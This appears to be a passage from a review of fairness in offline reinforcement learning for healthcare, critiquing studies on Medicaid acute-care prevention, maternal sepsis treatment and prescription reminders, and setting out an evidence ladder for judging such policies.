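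The researchers also trained a neural-network policy as a check. Its estimated value ranged from −4.3 to +4.2 between runs, although its true value cannot be above zero because no reward is positive. They regard these estimates as unstable and base their conclusions on the simpler ones.

### Fewer emergencies in a simulated Medicaid programme

Several of the same researchers reported a much larger benefit in *Reinforcement Learning to Prevent Acute Care Events Among Medicaid Populations* (Basu, Muralidharan and colleagues, 2025). The study used records of 3,175 patients in Virginia and Washington to train a program that recommends one of nine interventions, such as housing assistance or help with a chronic condition. The learning method, SARSA (state-action-reward-state-action), estimates the value of actions from the sequences that care teams followed. The share of patients with an emergency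 visit or hospital stay was 46% under the program's recommendations and 58% under standard practice, a difference of 12 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.2 to 21.8).

The reduction is a prediction of what would have happened, because nobody received care under the program. The researchers trained a neural network to predict how patients' states change after each intervention, then used it to simulate both approaches for 318 patients set aside for testing.

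The prediction is weakest where the program departs most from practice. The program recommended substance use support in 26% of cases, while care teams had offered it in fewer than 0.1%. The network had almost no examples of what this support does, so its predictions for these recommendations were mostly extrapolation. Basu and colleagues chose SARSA partly because they expected it to stay close to established practice, but it did not do so for substance use support.

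They also report a doubly robust estimate of 11.2 points and take it as a sign that unmeasured confounding is unlikely to have biased the result much, but such confounding could bias both estimates. Two reviewers read 200 charts where the program's recommendation differed from the care team's decision, and found plausible reasons for the recommendations, such as signs of substance use behind a patient's anxiety. This review makes the recommendations more credible, but it cannot show that following them would prevent emergencies. The researchers call for a randomised trial.

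The fairness results are harder to interpret because the paper describes them in two ways. The gap between men and women fell from 5.3% under standard practice to 3.8% under the program, and the gap between racial and ethnic groups fell from 8.9% to 5.6%. The abstract describes these as gaps in the rate of acute events, but the methods section defines them as the largest differences between groups in true or false positive rates, which measure how often predictions are right or wrong. These measures can give very different results, since a program can predict acute events equally well in two groups that have very different numbers of them. The racial and ethnic gap was still above the study's own limit of 5%.

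The estimated reduction in the racial gap is also surprisingly precise. Its confidence interval runs only from 1.1 to 5.5, while the interval for the overall reduction in events spans almost 20 points. A comparison between small groups should normally be less certain than one that uses everyone. If the test set resembled the whole sample, it included about 38 Black, 16 Hispanic and 3 Asian patients, and one more event among three patients changes their rate by 33 points. The researchers may have merged groups or averaged predicted probabilities instead of counting events. Either way, these figures are weak evidence that the program would make care more equal.

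### Pregnant patients with sepsis

A study that compares only a policy's recommendations doesn't need to estimate outcomes. In *Fair Reinforcement Learning for Maternal Sepsis Treatment*, Carey, McInerney and colleagues (2022) rebuilt a published deep Q-network that recommends sepsis treatment and tested whether its recommendations were similar for pregnant patients and others. Using records from a Boston hospital, they matched 74 sepsis patients with pregnancy-related diagnoses to 370 controls by age and sex. About 30% of each group died within 90 days.

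Doctors had given the controls slightly more vasopressors than the pregnant patients. The network's recommendations differed less between the two groups than the doctors' choices did. Carey and colleagues take this as a sign that the network is safe and fair for pregnant patients, though they caution that 74 patients are too few for a strong conclusion.

This test of action fairness assumes that similar doses are right for both groups. Carey and colleagues defend the assumption on the grounds that doctors have not agreed on a different treatment for pregnant patients. But the normal values of some measurements change in pregnancy. White blood cell counts rise, for example, so a network trained mostly on other patients might mistake a normal count for a sign of infection. To check for this, the researchers ranked the network's inputs by importance, but the rankings varied so much between ten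 retrained versions that they judged the method useless here.

A test of outcomes would have been even less informative. With ten decisions per patient and a 0.7 chance of agreement on each, only about two of the 74 histories would match all the network's recommendations. Most of these patients were probably also in the training data, since the researchers trained the network on the whole sepsis population and then examined every pregnant patient they could find.

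### When optimising the average widens a gap

Estimates by group are much more reliable when each person faces only one decision and past decisions were close to random. *Group-Sensitive Offline Contextual Bandits* (Guo, Luo and colleagues, 2025) studies such a problem, choosing when to remind patients to collect a prescription. In a contextual bandit, the program chooses an action based on a person's features, and the action does not affect any later state. The data contain 320,120 records, and the program can choose among 12 possible send times.

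If the 12 reminder times were equally common in the records, a new policy would match about 26,700 records, compared with a handful in a small group of sepsis patients. The pharmacies had sent each reminder as soon as the drug was ready, and Guo and colleagues treat this timing as nearly random. That may not be entirely right, because when a drug is ready could depend on when the patient saw a doctor, which could in turn depend on the patient's job or health.

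| Policy | Women's pickup rate | Men's pickup rate | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing practice | 73% | 69% | 4 points |
| Optimised for the average | 80% | 73% | 7 points |
| Optimised with a limit on the gap | 79% | 75% | 4 points |

Optimising the average helped both groups but helped women more. Limiting the gap brought it back to 4 points, with women doing an estimated 1 point worse and men 2 points better than without the limit. The constrained policy satisfies the no-harm condition relative to existing practice, but not relative to the unconstrained policy.

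When the estimated gap between the groups is too large, the method increases the weight on the worse-off group's reward and reduces the weight on the better-off group's. If the adjustment exceeds the original weight, the better-off group's weight becomes negative, and the program scores higher by harming that group. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that this may be undesirable. A designer can prevent it by capping the adjustment.

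The method was also tested on datasets that included the right answer for every person, so the reward of any action could be calculated instead of estimated. In one test, the program earned a reward for each student's exam grade it predicted correctly. Optimisation increased the gap between students with more and less educated parents from 2 to 14 percentage points. The constrained policy reduced the gap to 5 points with the same average reward of 0.61. This supports the finding that optimising an average can widen a gap, although predicting a grade does not in itself benefit the student.

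### What a trial can add

A trial that assigns people at random to a new policy or to usual care removes confounding, but small groups remain a problem. Suppose the true rates of acute events are 58% under usual care and 46% under the policy, as in the Medicaid simulation. A trial with about 540 people would have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. The trial would need about 2,100 people for the same chance of detecting that the policy helps one group by 12 points more than another group of the same size. If one group made up only 12% of participants, the trial would need about 5,100. Detecting a difference of 6 points would take four times as many people in each case.

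Micro-randomised trials get more information from each person by randomising every decision, such as whether to send a message this afternoon. HeartSteps, a series of studies on encouraging physical activity, helped to establish the design. With five decisions a day for six weeks, a trial of 100 people provides 21,000 randomised decisions, including 2,100 for a group of ten. Those 2,100 decisions are less informative than 2,100 separate people would be, because one person's responses tend to be similar.

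The design is best at measuring immediate responses. Zhao notes that mobile health studies often measure short-term behaviour instead of lasting health. Two groups may walk equally far after a message, but one may tire of the messages sooner. Comparing their health years later would require assigning people to whole policies.

Trials can also reveal how staff use a policy. If a policy recommends a drug equally often for groups A and B, but doctors follow 90% of the recommendations for A and 70% for B, patients in B will receive the recommended drug less often. For programmes that allocate scarce resources, such as calls to patients, randomising individuals can give misleading results. The people assigned to the new policy may do better only because they receive calls that would otherwise have gone to the others. Randomising whole clinics, each with its own staff, would avoid this.

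The PowerED data come from a trial that randomised counselling calls. Researchers later used the data to learn counterfactually fair policies, but the trial did not test those policies, so their fairness figures are still estimates.

### The evidence ladder

Zhao arranges the evidence for a healthcare policy as a ladder with six rungs, each depending on the ones below. The last column of the table applies the ladder to fairness between groups.

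| Rung | Typical evidence | What it can show about fairness |
|---|---|---|
| Formulation | Justification of the states, actions and rewards | Whose outcomes count and which groups to compare |
| Identification | Checks for missing data, confounding and rare treatments | Whether each group has enough comparable records |
| Estimation | Several off-policy estimates with their uncertainty | A plausible range for each group's return and for the gap |
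| Stress testing | Results under changed assumptions and in subgroups | Whether the gap stays small if groups respond differently or resources shrink |
| Prospective study | Silent trials, micro-randomised trials and controlled introductions | What the policy recommends for each group and, once it affects care, whether the groups benefit |
| Lifecycle | Monitoring and repeated audits | Whether a gap opens as patients and practice change |

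Zhao's first rung matters for fairness because every later test may miss a mistake made there. For example, if the reward counts only emergencies, a policy can appear to treat groups equally while one group waits longer for routine care. A silent trial, in which the program makes recommendations that nobody follows, can test action fairness but not outcome fairness.

Both Medicaid studies and the reminder study estimated what their policies would do and included some stress tests. The maternal sepsis study compared recommendations without estimating their effects on patients. A policy can also do well on one check and fail a more basic one. Two estimates for the Medicaid program that recommended substance use support agreed closely, but there were almost no records of that intervention.

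Zhao recommends that studies report the effective sample size and the share of decisions for which the records offer too little support. Reporting both by group would be more useful for judging fairness, since a reassuring overall figure can hide a group with almost no usable histories. Zhao also wants uncertainty to affect what a policy does, so the policy could leave the decision to a doctor where the records are too thin. This would protect small groups from untested recommendations, but if the policy works, the largest groups would benefit from it first.
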